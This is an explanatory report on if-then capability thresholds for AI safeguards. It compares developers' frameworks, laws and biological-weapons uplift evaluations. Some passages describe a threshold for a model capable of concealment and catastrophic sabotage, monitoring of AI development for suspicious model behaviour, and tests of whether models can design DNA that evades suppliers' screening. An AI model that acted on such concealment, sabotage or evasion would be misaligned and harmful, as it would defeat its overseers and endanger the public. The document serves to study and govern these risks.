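# Threshold triggers for AI safeguards: whether the thresholds can be observed and whether they stay stable

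## What an if-then safeguard is and what a trigger consists of

A threshold trigger for an AI safeguard is a rule, made in advance, that stated protections must be in place once an AI model reaches a stated level of ability or risk. Several AI companies have published such rules, and a few legislatures have started to ask for them. The rules cover dangers that may not exist yet when the rules are written, such as a model able to guide a beginner through making a biological weapon. A developer that adopts such a rule can keep releasing weaker models without the heavier protections, and the public gets a promise that those protections will be in place when the danger arises. The promise is useful only if the developer can tell when a model has reached the level, and if the level means the same thing for the next model, for a rival company and in two years' time.

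An AI model is a computer program that developers train rather than write by hand. They run it over huge amounts of text, images or other data and adjust its internal numbers, called weights, until it does useful work. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence that over 100 experts helped to produce, uses the term "general-purpose AI" for models that can perform many kinds of task. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given moment. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without a fixed figure for size or computing power, and its boundary shifts as the technology and the tools around it change. A threshold is meant to stay where its author set it even as the frontier shifts.

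A capability test, or evaluation, gives evidence of what a model can do by setting it tasks, such as answering virology exam questions or breaking into a practice computer network. The model usually works inside a harness, which is software that gives it tools, memory and instructions. Testers also have to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation, because a model that fails under one prompt may succeed under another.

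Safeguards are measures that keep a capable model from doing harm. Bengio and colleagues sort the technical ones into methods for building a safer model (such as removing dangerous material from its training data), controls during use (such as filters on requests and answers), and tools for tracking models and their output after release. Security for the weights also matters, because anyone with a copy can retrain the model to stop refusing harmful requests. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on severe risks, including the tests the developer will run and the safeguards that follow from the results.

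### How if-then commitments arose

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, credits the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit research group, with first suggesting the idea, and was the first major AI company to publish such a policy. Version 1.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) took effect on 19 September of that year. Anthropic sorted its models into "AI safety levels", loosely based on the biosafety levels that the US government uses for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. It put its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half of a list of tasks that test for early signs that a model can copy itself and keep running unaided. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay a release whenever the safeguards required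 for a model's level were not yet in place. It did not define level 4 but promised to do so before training any level 3 model.

A week later the centre's evaluation team, then called ARC Evals and now the separate organisation METR, set out the general scheme in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). It lists five things a good policy should cover: the capabilities beyond which scaling up becomes unsafe, the protections needed up to that point, the tests that give early warning, the response if protections fall behind, and how outsiders can check that all this happens. Development would halt if the tests found danger and continue if they didn't, so METR hoped the scheme would win over both people who expected danger soon and people who thought the worry premature. METR qualified this argument with "if the evaluations are sufficiently accurate!"

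OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, according to Anthropic (2026), which had by then found its own pre-set capability levels more ambiguous than it expected. Governments took up the idea at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, where 16 companies, including Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Samsung and the Chinese firm Zhipu.ai, agreed to the voluntary commitments reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable" unless adequately mitigated. It also agreed not to develop or deploy a model at all if no safeguard could keep the risk below the threshold. Companies could base their thresholds on capabilities, estimates of risk, existing safeguards or the context of use,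 but it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." At the same summit, 27 nations agreed to work on shared risk thresholds, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*.

These safeguards are usually called if-then commitments, a name that came a little later than the idea. Holden Karnofsky, who had worked with METR on the original idea, credited the term to another paper in his September 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* summarizes the idea this way: "If an AI model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place." If the mitigations are not ready, the developer delays release, further development or both. Karnofsky thought the scheme suited sudden, preventable disasters but was a poor fit for harms that build up from many small incidents, where noticing and reacting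 may work better. He also described the whole effort as prototyping and warned that many of the tests then in use might look ill-conceived within a year or two. Safety frameworks have since become more common, and Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025.

### The steps of a trigger

A trigger is the whole rule, from the feared harm to the protection against it. For example, an invented developer, Alder, fears that its next model will let a person with no hacking skill break into the computers of a small waterworks and stop the pumps. Alder has to describe the feared harm about this narrowly, with an attacker, a target and a kind of damage, because "misuse in cyberspace" is too vague to test for.

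Alder cannot test beginners on a real waterworks, so it builds a copy of a waterworks network and gives the model 50 tasks on it. The indicator is the number of tasks the model solves. Alder could have chosen a more informative indicator, at greater expense. In Karnofsky's ranking of the options for weapons, the ideal is an experiment in which beginners attempt the real thing, some with the model and some without it. The difference between the groups would be the model's uplift, but nobody can run that experiment. Laboratory trials with a harmless substitute are more realistic but slow and expensive, and most developers in 2024 relied on quick question sets. Quick tests usually pose an easier problem than the harm does, so if the model fails one, Alder has fair grounds to rule out the danger, provided that its testers tried hard enough. A pass alone does not show that the danger is real,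 because the model might still fail at a real waterworks.

The threshold is the level at which Alder thinks the danger begins, which it sets at a model that can bring a beginner through the entire attack in at least half of all attempts. Karnofsky's own example similarly describes an attacker with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise, who with the model's advice has a substantial chance (for instance, over 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. Alder's threshold concerns what people could do to pumps with the model's help, but its indicator is a test score out of 50. To connect the two, Alder asks security experts what a model at the threshold would score, and they settle on about 35. A trigger needs an estimate like this whenever its indicator measures something other than the danger itself.

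Alder will act at 25 tasks rather than 35, and the gap of ten is its safety margin. It needs this margin because the model may improve between tests, the testers may have missed a better way of prompting it, and the safeguards take time to build. Anthropic's 2023 policy shows how a developer can try to size the gap. Anthropic measured progress in "effective compute", roughly the computing power that a model's training would have taken without any improvement in technique. It would test after every fourfold increase, and it aimed to place the warning mark a factor of six below the level it was worried about. In the worst case, a model falls just short of the mark at one test and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next. It is then over the mark by almost a factor of four, which leaves a margin of about 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. This holds only if the mark really is a factor of six below the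 dangerous level. Anthropic also planned a separate test every three months to catch gains from better tools and fine-tuning, which can come without new large-scale training.

After the test, someone reads the score and can decide that it was a false alarm, so the score does not set off the safeguard automatically. In June the model solves 27 tasks, which is past the mark for action but, as far as anyone can tell, short of the threshold. Alder's rule names a safety officer who must respond within two weeks, and she has some room for judgement. Anthropic also had some in 2023. If the safeguards for the next level already existed, Anthropic would switch them on and continue training. If they did not, it would pause and examine whether the test had been too cautious. If it had, Anthropic could write new tests, amend the policy and resume. If the model proved close to the danger, training would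 stay paused until the safeguards were ready. If the model was already past the next level, Anthropic would lock down the weights at once, and senior executives would meet to consider deleting them.

The last step is the safeguard. Alder will filter out requests for help with attacks on industrial control systems and move the model's weights to isolated servers that only a few employees can reach. It will not release the model until both protections work. Karnofsky's example uses the same two kinds of protection but defines them by the results they must achieve. In his example, a determined user must reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and a terrorist group must be highly unlikely to obtain the weights.

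### What a threshold can be set on

Alder chose a capability, but developers and regulators have other quantities to choose from.

- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, favour it as a first filter because developers can measure it early and outsiders can verify it.
- Perplexity expresses how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so that a lower figure means a better model, and Anthropic came near to using it in 2023 when it named cross-entropy loss, of which perplexity is the exponential, as one way to track effective compute.
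- A capability threshold names something that a model can do or help a person do, and it is the commonest kind in safety frameworks according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body.
- Expected harm, the quantity behind risk thresholds, is a forecast of damage, which Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, calculate for each route of attack as the number of attempts a year, times the chance that an attempt succeeds, times the harm done by a success.

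A rule-maker can use more than one type of threshold. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) proposes using compute thresholds to identify models that warrant a closer look, then using capability and risk thresholds to help decide whether a high-stakes step may go ahead and with what extra protection.

### Observability, stability and transfer

Observability is how reliably and how early the available tests can detect that a model has crossed the threshold. Alder's trigger has poor observability if some models that score 20 could still carry out the attack, or if scores tend to jump from 15 to 45 between two rounds of testing. A test that flags harmless models is also unreliable, and METR worried about both this error and missed warnings.

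A trigger is stable if the same measurement and threshold keep their meaning when the model, test conditions, setting or date changes. Either can fail without the other. If a better harness raises an unchanged model's score from 20 tasks to 30, Alder's measurement is unstable. If waterworks everywhere replace their old control software, the model still scores 30 on Alder's copy, but that score is now weak evidence about a real attack, so the threshold has lost its meaning.

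Transfer means using a threshold somewhere other than where its author set it, and there are two quite different kinds. Transfer within AI takes a threshold from one model, developer or setting to another. For example, a rival might adopt Alder's mark of 25, or Alder, which chose the mark for a model behind a filter on its own servers, might apply it to a model whose weights it gives away. Anterola and colleagues want common minimum thresholds for the whole industry, and they complain that companies' current ones differ substantially and often rest on private tests that outsiders cannot check. Transfer from other industries draws on reactors, banks or hospitals, where people have worked with trigger rules for much longer. A pressure limit or a capital ratio doesn't apply to a language model, but the design of the rule might, such as how wide a margin to leave or who may overrule an alarm.

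### The case for triggers in four premises

The argument that triggers of this kind will keep people safe rests on four premises, and it needs all of them together.

1. Danger follows some quantity. There has to be something measurable that rises with the danger, closely enough for a line drawn on it to separate the models that need a safeguard from those that do not. For Alder, a model that solves more of the 50 tasks must also be more help to a real intruder.

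2. Developers can observe that quantity in time. The tests must pick up the approach to the threshold while there is still time to act, on the model at its best and without constant false alarms.

3. The threshold holds across models, settings and dates. Alder's officer relies on this whenever she applies last year's mark to this year's model, and a regulator who wants one rule for every company relies on it even more.

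4. The safeguards can be ready, and the developer will apply them. The first half is a matter of engineering. When Karnofsky wrote, nobody knew how to make a model refuse harmful requests reliably without making it refuse nearly everything, and he saw no guarantee of a solution by any given date. The second half concerns what a company will do when a pause costs it money or a lead. Both METR and Karnofsky allowed for a clause that would release a developer from its promise if less careful rivals were pressing ahead, and METR wanted any developer that invoked it to state openly that its scaling was no longer safe.

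## Capability thresholds as developers and laws have written them

Like Alder, every real developer that has a threshold wrote its own. By December 2025 a dozen companies had published a safety framework, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares them. Nine of the 12 frameworks contain capability thresholds (all but Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's). Nine give conditions for halting deployment and eight give conditions for halting development, but these are not always the same companies' frameworks. Naver, a South Korean internet company, has conditions for halting deployment but no capability threshold. Magic, which builds coding models, has conditions for halting development but none for deployment. Only six frameworks contain all three: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, a technology group from Abu Dhabi.

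### The wording at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

The table condenses the three developers' documents, which differ in age. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 8 July 2026, and the company was considering another update that November, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 2025, and OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting it. Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework dates from September 2025, according to Anterola and colleagues.

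| Threshold | What the model must be able to do | For whom | Compared with | Safeguard that follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Give significant help in making or obtaining, and using, a weapon that could do catastrophic damage | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | Not stated | Filters, access controls, hunts for ways around the filters, security for the weights |
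| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Stand in for a scarce world-leading specialist from design to release | A well-resourced team | The best AI models of 2023 | Protections at least as strong, over more uses; warnings to policymakers |
| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, High | Give meaningful help that enables someone to create a known threat | Novices with a basic relevant background | Tools available in 2021 | Safeguards before deployment, security controls during development |
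| OpenAI, biology and chemistry, Critical | Enable a highly dangerous novel threat, or carry out the full engineering or synthesis of a threat unaided | An expert, or no human at all | Not stated | Safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans a release |
| Google DeepMind, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Give uplift that adds expected harm "at severe scale" in reference scenarios | Actors with low to medium resources | No generative AI | Security for the weights, limits on deployment |
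| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | – | – | – |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the finding and exploiting of useful flaws | Not stated | Not stated | As for High above |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems unaided, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack from a general goal | Not stated | Not stated | As for Critical above |
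| Google DeepMind, cyber | Give enough uplift in high-impact attacks to add expected harm "at severe scale" | Not stated | No generative AI | Security for the weights, limits on deployment |
| Anthropic, automated AI research | Replace all its research staff at competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress | Anthropic itself | Progress without significant help from AI | Stronger security research, monitoring of AI development, alignment tests, outside review |

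OpenAI and Google DeepMind have thresholds for automated AI research too. OpenAI calls the category AI self-improvement, and Google DeepMind has a set of levels for machine learning research and development. Anterola and colleagues think that a single minimum standard, based on how fast AI progresses, could cover all three developers' wording. They don't think a single standard could cover OpenAI's Critical level in cyber, because neither of the other companies has an equivalent.

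Anthropic also has a threshold that depends partly on how people use a model. To reach it, a model must be heavily relied on by an organisation and have wide access to sensitive assets. The model must also be capable enough of independent action and concealment that it could plausibly commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences later on. The same model could be below this threshold in a customer's office but above it inside Anthropic, where it might influence the training of its successors.

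### Biology: who gets the help, and compared with what

Developers do not agree on who counts as a beginner. OpenAI calls anyone with a basic relevant technical background a novice, and Anthropic's example is someone with an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. Microsoft's framework calls a person with that kind of education a "medium-skilled actor" and puts low-skilled people under a separate, higher grade. A biology graduate could therefore be a novice under OpenAI's definition and medium-skilled under Microsoft's. G42 sets its threshold at someone with only introductory experience of biology. A test on graduate students would fit Anthropic's wording well but G42's poorly, because a model that helps a graduate may be of little use to someone who has never worked in a laboratory.

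The baselines differ even more. OpenAI measures a model's help to novices against the tools of 2021. Anthropic's baseline for novel weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Google DeepMind's baseline is a world with no generative AI. None of these baselines moves when a competitor releases a new model. If OpenAI compared its model with whatever was already on the market, each release by any company would raise the baseline for the next one. A long series of models could then enable beginners to build a weapon without any single model adding much. A fixed baseline prevents this, but it makes the test harder to run because the comparison group has to work without tools that most people now use every day.

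Companies can still consider competitors when deciding how to respond to a crossed threshold. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI considers other developers' behaviour when it assesses marginal risk. Anthropic also allows itself to argue that its models add relatively little to the danger that other systems already pose. If that argument plays a major part in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic must publish what it knows about its competitors' capabilities and protections. In that case, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the risk report, which ordinarily needs approval only from the chief executive and one designated officer.

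### AI research: a threshold on the pace of progress

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is unusual because most of it concerns the company's progress rather than a task a model can perform. The threshold is reached if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress as a whole runs at twice its earlier pace and automated research plausibly accounts for much of the increase.

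Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, developers each year triple both the computing power they use and what they get out of each unit of it, so effective computing power grows by a factor of 3 × 3 = 9 in one year and 9 × 9 = 81 in two. Doubling the pace would require roughly the 81-fold increase in a single year. This is much more demanding than doubling researchers' productivity, since twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. An earlier wording could have meant either, and Anthropic clarified it in April 2026 after readers pointed out the ambiguity.

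To meet the threshold, progress must also be twice as fast as Anthropic would have expected without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. The company must think it plausible that automation, and not just more staff or chips, is largely responsible, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Suppose AI tools kept progress at a ninefold yearly increase when it would otherwise have slowed to threefold. AI would be making an enormous difference, but Anthropic would not consider the threshold met, because the overall pace had not risen.

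The wording also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that on 10 November 2026 the company declared in a stock market filing that it had met the threshold, basing this on models it expected to have in the future. Five days earlier, METR had found it plausible, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), that the models of mid-July had already crossed the threshold.

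### The safeguards that Anthropic promises

For every threshold, Anthropic's current policy lists what the company will do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry recommendations are more ambitious, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following them alone. The gap is small for known biological weapons, where the company expects to keep meeting its own recommendation. For novel weapons, Anthropic promises less than it recommends. It commits to protections at least as strong as its current ones, over a wider range of uses, but recommends that the industry make even well-resourced attackers unlikely to steal a model or get around its safeguards. Meeting that recommendation would probably require security at about the fourth of the five levels defined by RAND, a research institute.

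When its models reach the AI research threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development activity and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. It also promises ambitious research projects on security, systematic tests of its models' behaviour, and risk reports that at least one outside expert has reviewed. In a post on 30 November 2026, chief executive Dario Amodei announced that the company would also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. He recommended 60 to 90 days in the same post, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving*.

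The AI research threshold also determines when Anthropic must delay its work. Anthropic calls a model past this threshold "highly capable" and promises delay in two situations. If it has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If there is strong evidence that every competitor at this level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are as good as theirs. It makes no such promise if a careless competitor is level with it, although it says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too. These commitments are narrower than those they replaced in version 2.2, the version METR used when it counted Anthropic's framework among those with halting conditions.

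### Abilities, added harm, outcomes and scores

A threshold can be defined by what a model is able to do, as both of OpenAI's cyber levels are. OpenAI's Critical cyber level applies regardless of whether criminals would use the model or whether other software could do the same job. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is defined by added harm, so an evaluator needs to forecast what attackers would do with the model and without it. The type of threshold can vary within a single framework, since OpenAI's High level for biology involves a comparison with a 2021 baseline and its cyber levels involve no such comparison.

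Meta's framework starts with outcomes the company wants to prevent, such as the spread of known, medium-impact biological weapons to people of low or moderate skill. For each outcome, it lists scenarios that could lead to it, such as a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory work consistently. A model reaches Meta's critical threshold if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios, and Meta will stop development if it cannot reduce the risk. Whether a model reaches the threshold therefore depends heavily on what "uniquely" means. If two companies' models could each guide the same group through the same work, either company might claim that its model did not uniquely enable the scenario.

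Magic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, rely more than the others on scores in standard tests, or benchmarks. Outsiders with the same test can check a company's claim, but a test score, like Alder's 25 tasks out of 50, is only an indicator of the danger. Magic also describes the danger itself, as a model that enables a non-expert to make a viable pandemic agent, and promises to develop detailed tests before it deploys frontier coding models.

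Microsoft prefers to state thresholds in words while understanding of these risks is still developing, because words leave more flexibility. Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will decide whether a model is over a threshold. It therefore asks for a strong argument about the danger instead of a particular score, and concedes that companies may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. Outsiders then have to judge the quality of Anthropic's reasoning, which is harder than checking whether a score is above a set number.

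### One model under three cyber rules

Suppose Alder's next model can find unknown flaws in the software that ordinary hospitals use and break in through them without human help, but fails against better-defended systems such as banks and power grids. Under OpenAI's rules, the model would reach High because it automates the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. It would not reach Critical, which requires success against many hardened critical systems or new kinds of attack on hardened targets. Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, so the model would not trigger anything under it.

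Applying Google DeepMind's rule requires calculating how much damage a model adds. Suppose that without generative AI, attackers make 400 serious attempts on hospitals a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success does $20 million of damage. That is 20 successful attacks and $400 million of damage a year. With Alder's model, attackers make 600 attempts and 10 percent succeed, which gives 60 successful attacks and $1.2 billion of damage. The model therefore adds $800 million a year. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to a "severe scale" but gives no figure, so an evaluator would place the model under the threshold if they took severe to mean $1 billion a year, and over it if they took it to mean $500 million.

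A model could also cross Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's. Suppose it cannot carry out an attack itself but advises human teams so well that 20 percent of their 400 attempts succeed. The damage rises to $1.6 billion, an increase of $1.2 billion, and the model crosses even the stricter reading of Google DeepMind's threshold. OpenAI could reasonably put it below High, because skilled attackers would be as scarce as before and the model would not have removed that bottleneck.

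Anterola and colleagues say that OpenAI's High threshold and Google DeepMind's threshold describe roughly the same harm, and they think a common standard at this level is feasible. That seems right for a model that enables large attacks on well-defended targets, since it would probably cross both thresholds. But a moderately dangerous model can cross one without crossing the other, and the first models to approach either threshold will likely be of this kind.

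### What the law adds

Legislators in California, New York and the European Union built on developers' voluntary frameworks, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) requires a large frontier developer to write a framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover how the developer defines and assesses the thresholds it uses to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, and it may set thresholds in several tiers. The law makes the framework binding, unlike a purely voluntary one, but lets the developer choose the capabilities and levels.

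The law does specify the harm. SB 53 covers risks that could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires developers to have a framework, and Anterola and colleagues give the same definition of catastrophic risk for both laws. In California the damage has to come from a single incident. Alder's model makes possible 40 extra attacks on hospitals a year, which cost $20 million each and $800 million in total, but no single attack would come close to $1 billion.

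A developer's own policy can also define catastrophe differently from the law. Anthropic's policy uses the term for existential threats or a fundamental destabilisation of global systems, and its threshold for novel weapons concerns events at least comparable to Covid-19. An attack that seriously injured 60 people would be a catastrophe under SB 53 but far too small to meet either of these descriptions. Anthropic handles the difference by meeting the legal requirements in separate documents, so its Responsible Scaling Policy does not include everything California requires of it.

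The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act, has more detailed rules for the form of a threshold. For each systemic risk it identifies, a company that signs must define risk tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add a model's tendencies, estimates of risk or other measures. The tiers must be measurable, and there must be at least one that the model has not yet reached. This last rule is useful because a company whose model reaches the top tier has to write a higher one. Tiers with wording like Google DeepMind's "severe scale" are harder to measure unless the company also decides how much harm that is.

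### Who sets the threshold

In all of these cases the company sets the threshold. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes to it, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The officer also decides how to interpret unclear wording. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group approves the descriptions of possible harm on which the company bases its thresholds. Google DeepMind identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and bases its thresholds on the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause harm in those ways.

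Anthropic would like outside bodies, at least in the long run, to determine which developers have to make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough, preferably under national laws that apply similar standards of evidence. Anterola and colleagues want a common minimum that would still leave each company free to be stricter. They worked out an illustrative figure for cyber attacks from estimates of criminal damage and tests on a simulated company network, though many of the numbers are their own assumptions. They found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any figure.

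## Whether a crossing can be observed: biological weapons thresholds

Developers have come close to agreeing on a threshold for biological weapons. The Frontier Model Forum compared six member companies' frameworks in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) and found only slight variations. A model crosses the threshold if it significantly helps people with limited scientific training obtain, produce or use such a weapon, compared with the other resources they have. The companies call this help "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Forum concedes that each company must still judge how much help that means. Even if they agreed on an amount, developers could not test beginners on a real weapon, so they use safer evidence to infer whether a model crosses the threshold.

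### From a test score to a weapon

The inference goes from what a model knows, to what it can do in a practical task, to how much it helps a real person, to the harm that person could then cause. Strong results at one stage don't guarantee anything at the next.

Knowledge tests are quick and cheap. One leading model did better than 94 percent of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of hard questions about practical laboratory problems, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). But laboratory work also takes manual skill and trained observation, which question sets do not test. Scores can also understate or overstate what a model knows. A model that refuses a dangerous question gets no marks even if it knows the answer, so Anthropic also tests a version without safeguards (*System Card* for Claude Opus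 5, 2026). A model may also score too well because it saw the answers during training.

In a practical task, the model plans or designs something over many steps. This is closer to real work, but the score depends heavily on the grading. For example, one test measures whether a model can design DNA that would get past the safety checks at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic is not confident that a higher score on this test means a better chance of evading the real checks. A model's own score also doesn't measure what it could do with specialised design software. The Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) examines that combination.

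A capable model does not necessarily make its user capable, because a beginner may ask the wrong question or not notice that an answer is wrong. Uplift trials can measure how much a model helps its users, but they are expensive, so most have been small. The participants are students or contractors with limited time rather than determined attackers.

Someone who knows enough to make a biological weapon still needs a laboratory, materials and a way to avoid arrest. The Frontier Model Forum therefore recommends using the threshold mainly to decide whether a model needs further assessment or more safeguards. WDBO reported that between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic caught unnamed people seeking its models' help with work that might have led to a biological weapon. These attempts do not show how far the people would have got, with or without the models.

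### Why a failed test is stronger evidence than a pass

Like Alder's practice network, a quick biology test is better at ruling out danger than at confirming it. An example with invented numbers shows how large the difference is. Suppose a developer thinks, before testing, that its new model has a 20 percent chance of being over the threshold. Suppose also that 95 percent of dangerous models would pass the test, as would 40 percent of harmless ones.

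Of 100 such models, 20 would be dangerous, and 19 of those would pass. The other 80 would be harmless, and 32 of those would pass. Of the 51 models that pass, 19 are dangerous, so a pass raises the probability of danger from 20 percent to about 37 percent. Of the 49 that fail, only one is dangerous, so a fail lowers the probability to about 2 percent. A pass multiplies the odds of danger by 0.95 ÷ 0.40, or about 2.4, and a fail divides them by 0.60 ÷ 0.05, or 12. The developer can reasonably rule out the danger after a fail, but after a pass the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

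A fail is this reassuring only if the testers drew out the model's full ability. If poor prompting made 30 percent of the dangerous models fail instead of 5 percent, six of the 54 models that failed would be dangerous, or about 11 percent.

The test also loses its value as models improve, because general progress in biology raises the scores of harmless models too. Once 95 percent of harmless models pass, the passes include 76 harmless models and 19 dangerous ones. A model that passes then has a 20 percent chance of being dangerous (19 out of 95), the same as the developer's estimate before the test. A model that fails also has a 20 percent chance, because one of the five that fail is dangerous. At that point the developer can no longer use a fail to rule out danger, and a pass was never enough to confirm it.

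Test makers have responded by asking harder questions. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *SecureBio AI*, say their organisation spent 2025 moving from testing whether a model knows biology to testing whether it meaningfully expands people's ability to do harm.

### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold for the stronger protections of AI safety level 3, or ASL-3. The model's *System card* bases this judgment on uplift trials, virology tasks, knowledge questions and red-teaming, in which experts try to get dangerous help out of a model. Anthropic's policy at the time required the protections if a model had reached the threshold or if the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below it, so Anthropic switched them on. *Activating ASL3 protections* explains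 that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed them and might remove them if it turned out not to.

The most direct evidence came from a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, and the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025). *Human uplift trials* lists no such trial at six other developers, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, report a 2.53-fold uplift from Claude Opus 4. With groups this small, one or two unusually able people could have shifted that figure considerably, and acquiring a weapon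 takes much more than a good written plan. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless say that Anthropic's trials contributed to the ASL-3 decision.

The new protections included filters that block dangerous requests and answers. But until April 2026, the filters did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

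OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can use a web browser and other software by itself. It treated the system as High capability in biology and chemistry, but said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The ability to give such help is close to OpenAI's definition of High, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, acted without having found that its model had crossed the threshold.

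### Anthropic's findings in 2026

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with its models, now label its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and its threshold for novel ones CB-2. To cross CB-2, a model must be able to stand in for a world-leading specialist.

Anthropic finds it difficult to say with full confidence whether any of its models crosses CB-1, and it has largely stopped trying to settle the question. It "conservatively" treated Claude Sonnet 4.6 as having CB-1 capabilities, then treated Claude Opus 5 the same way in July 2026 because Opus 5 is broadly more capable. It also treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as having these capabilities. Anthropic took a firmer view of Claude Mythos Preview in April, according to *Section 2*, a reader's summary of that model's system card. It thought the model had probably crossed CB-1 because its "specific, actionable information"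 might save even experts substantial time.

Anthropic argues that a precise finding matters less once the protections are in place. This is reasonable when the only question is whether to release a model with those protections. But a government could not use a series of cautious presumptions to count how many models can help a graduate build a weapon.

The automated tests can now rule out little. For each test, Anthropic sets a level of performance that it considers notable, and Claude Opus 5 reached that level on all but one.

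| Test | Level Anthropic considers notable | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks (CB-1) | Above 0.80 | 0.802 and 0.872 |
| Virology questions with images (CB-1) | 0.221, the experts' average | 0.59 |
| Designing DNA that evades suppliers' checks (CB-1) | Success for all 10 target organisms | 7 of 10 |
| Designing RNA and predicting its properties (CB-2) | Average above the 75th percentile of 57 skilled people | Reached |
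| Predicting which altered parts of a harmless virus work (CB-2) | Better than a specialist protein model | Reached |

Anthropic nevertheless found that Claude Opus 5 does not cross CB-2. Anthropic considers passing its CB-2 tests a necessary but insufficient sign that a model can design new biological sequences. It based its finding mainly on a comparison with another of its models, Claude Mythos 5. The two did about equally well on the automated tests, but Anthropic also asked each to plan and run a 24-hour project to design 30 proteins on a budget of $10,000. Mythos 5 delivered all 30 designs. An early version of Opus 5 delivered 17 unranked designs in one attempt and none in another, and it repeatedly got stuck checking its own work. Because Anthropic considered Opus 5 the weaker model, it ran no uplift trials or expert red-teaming on it.

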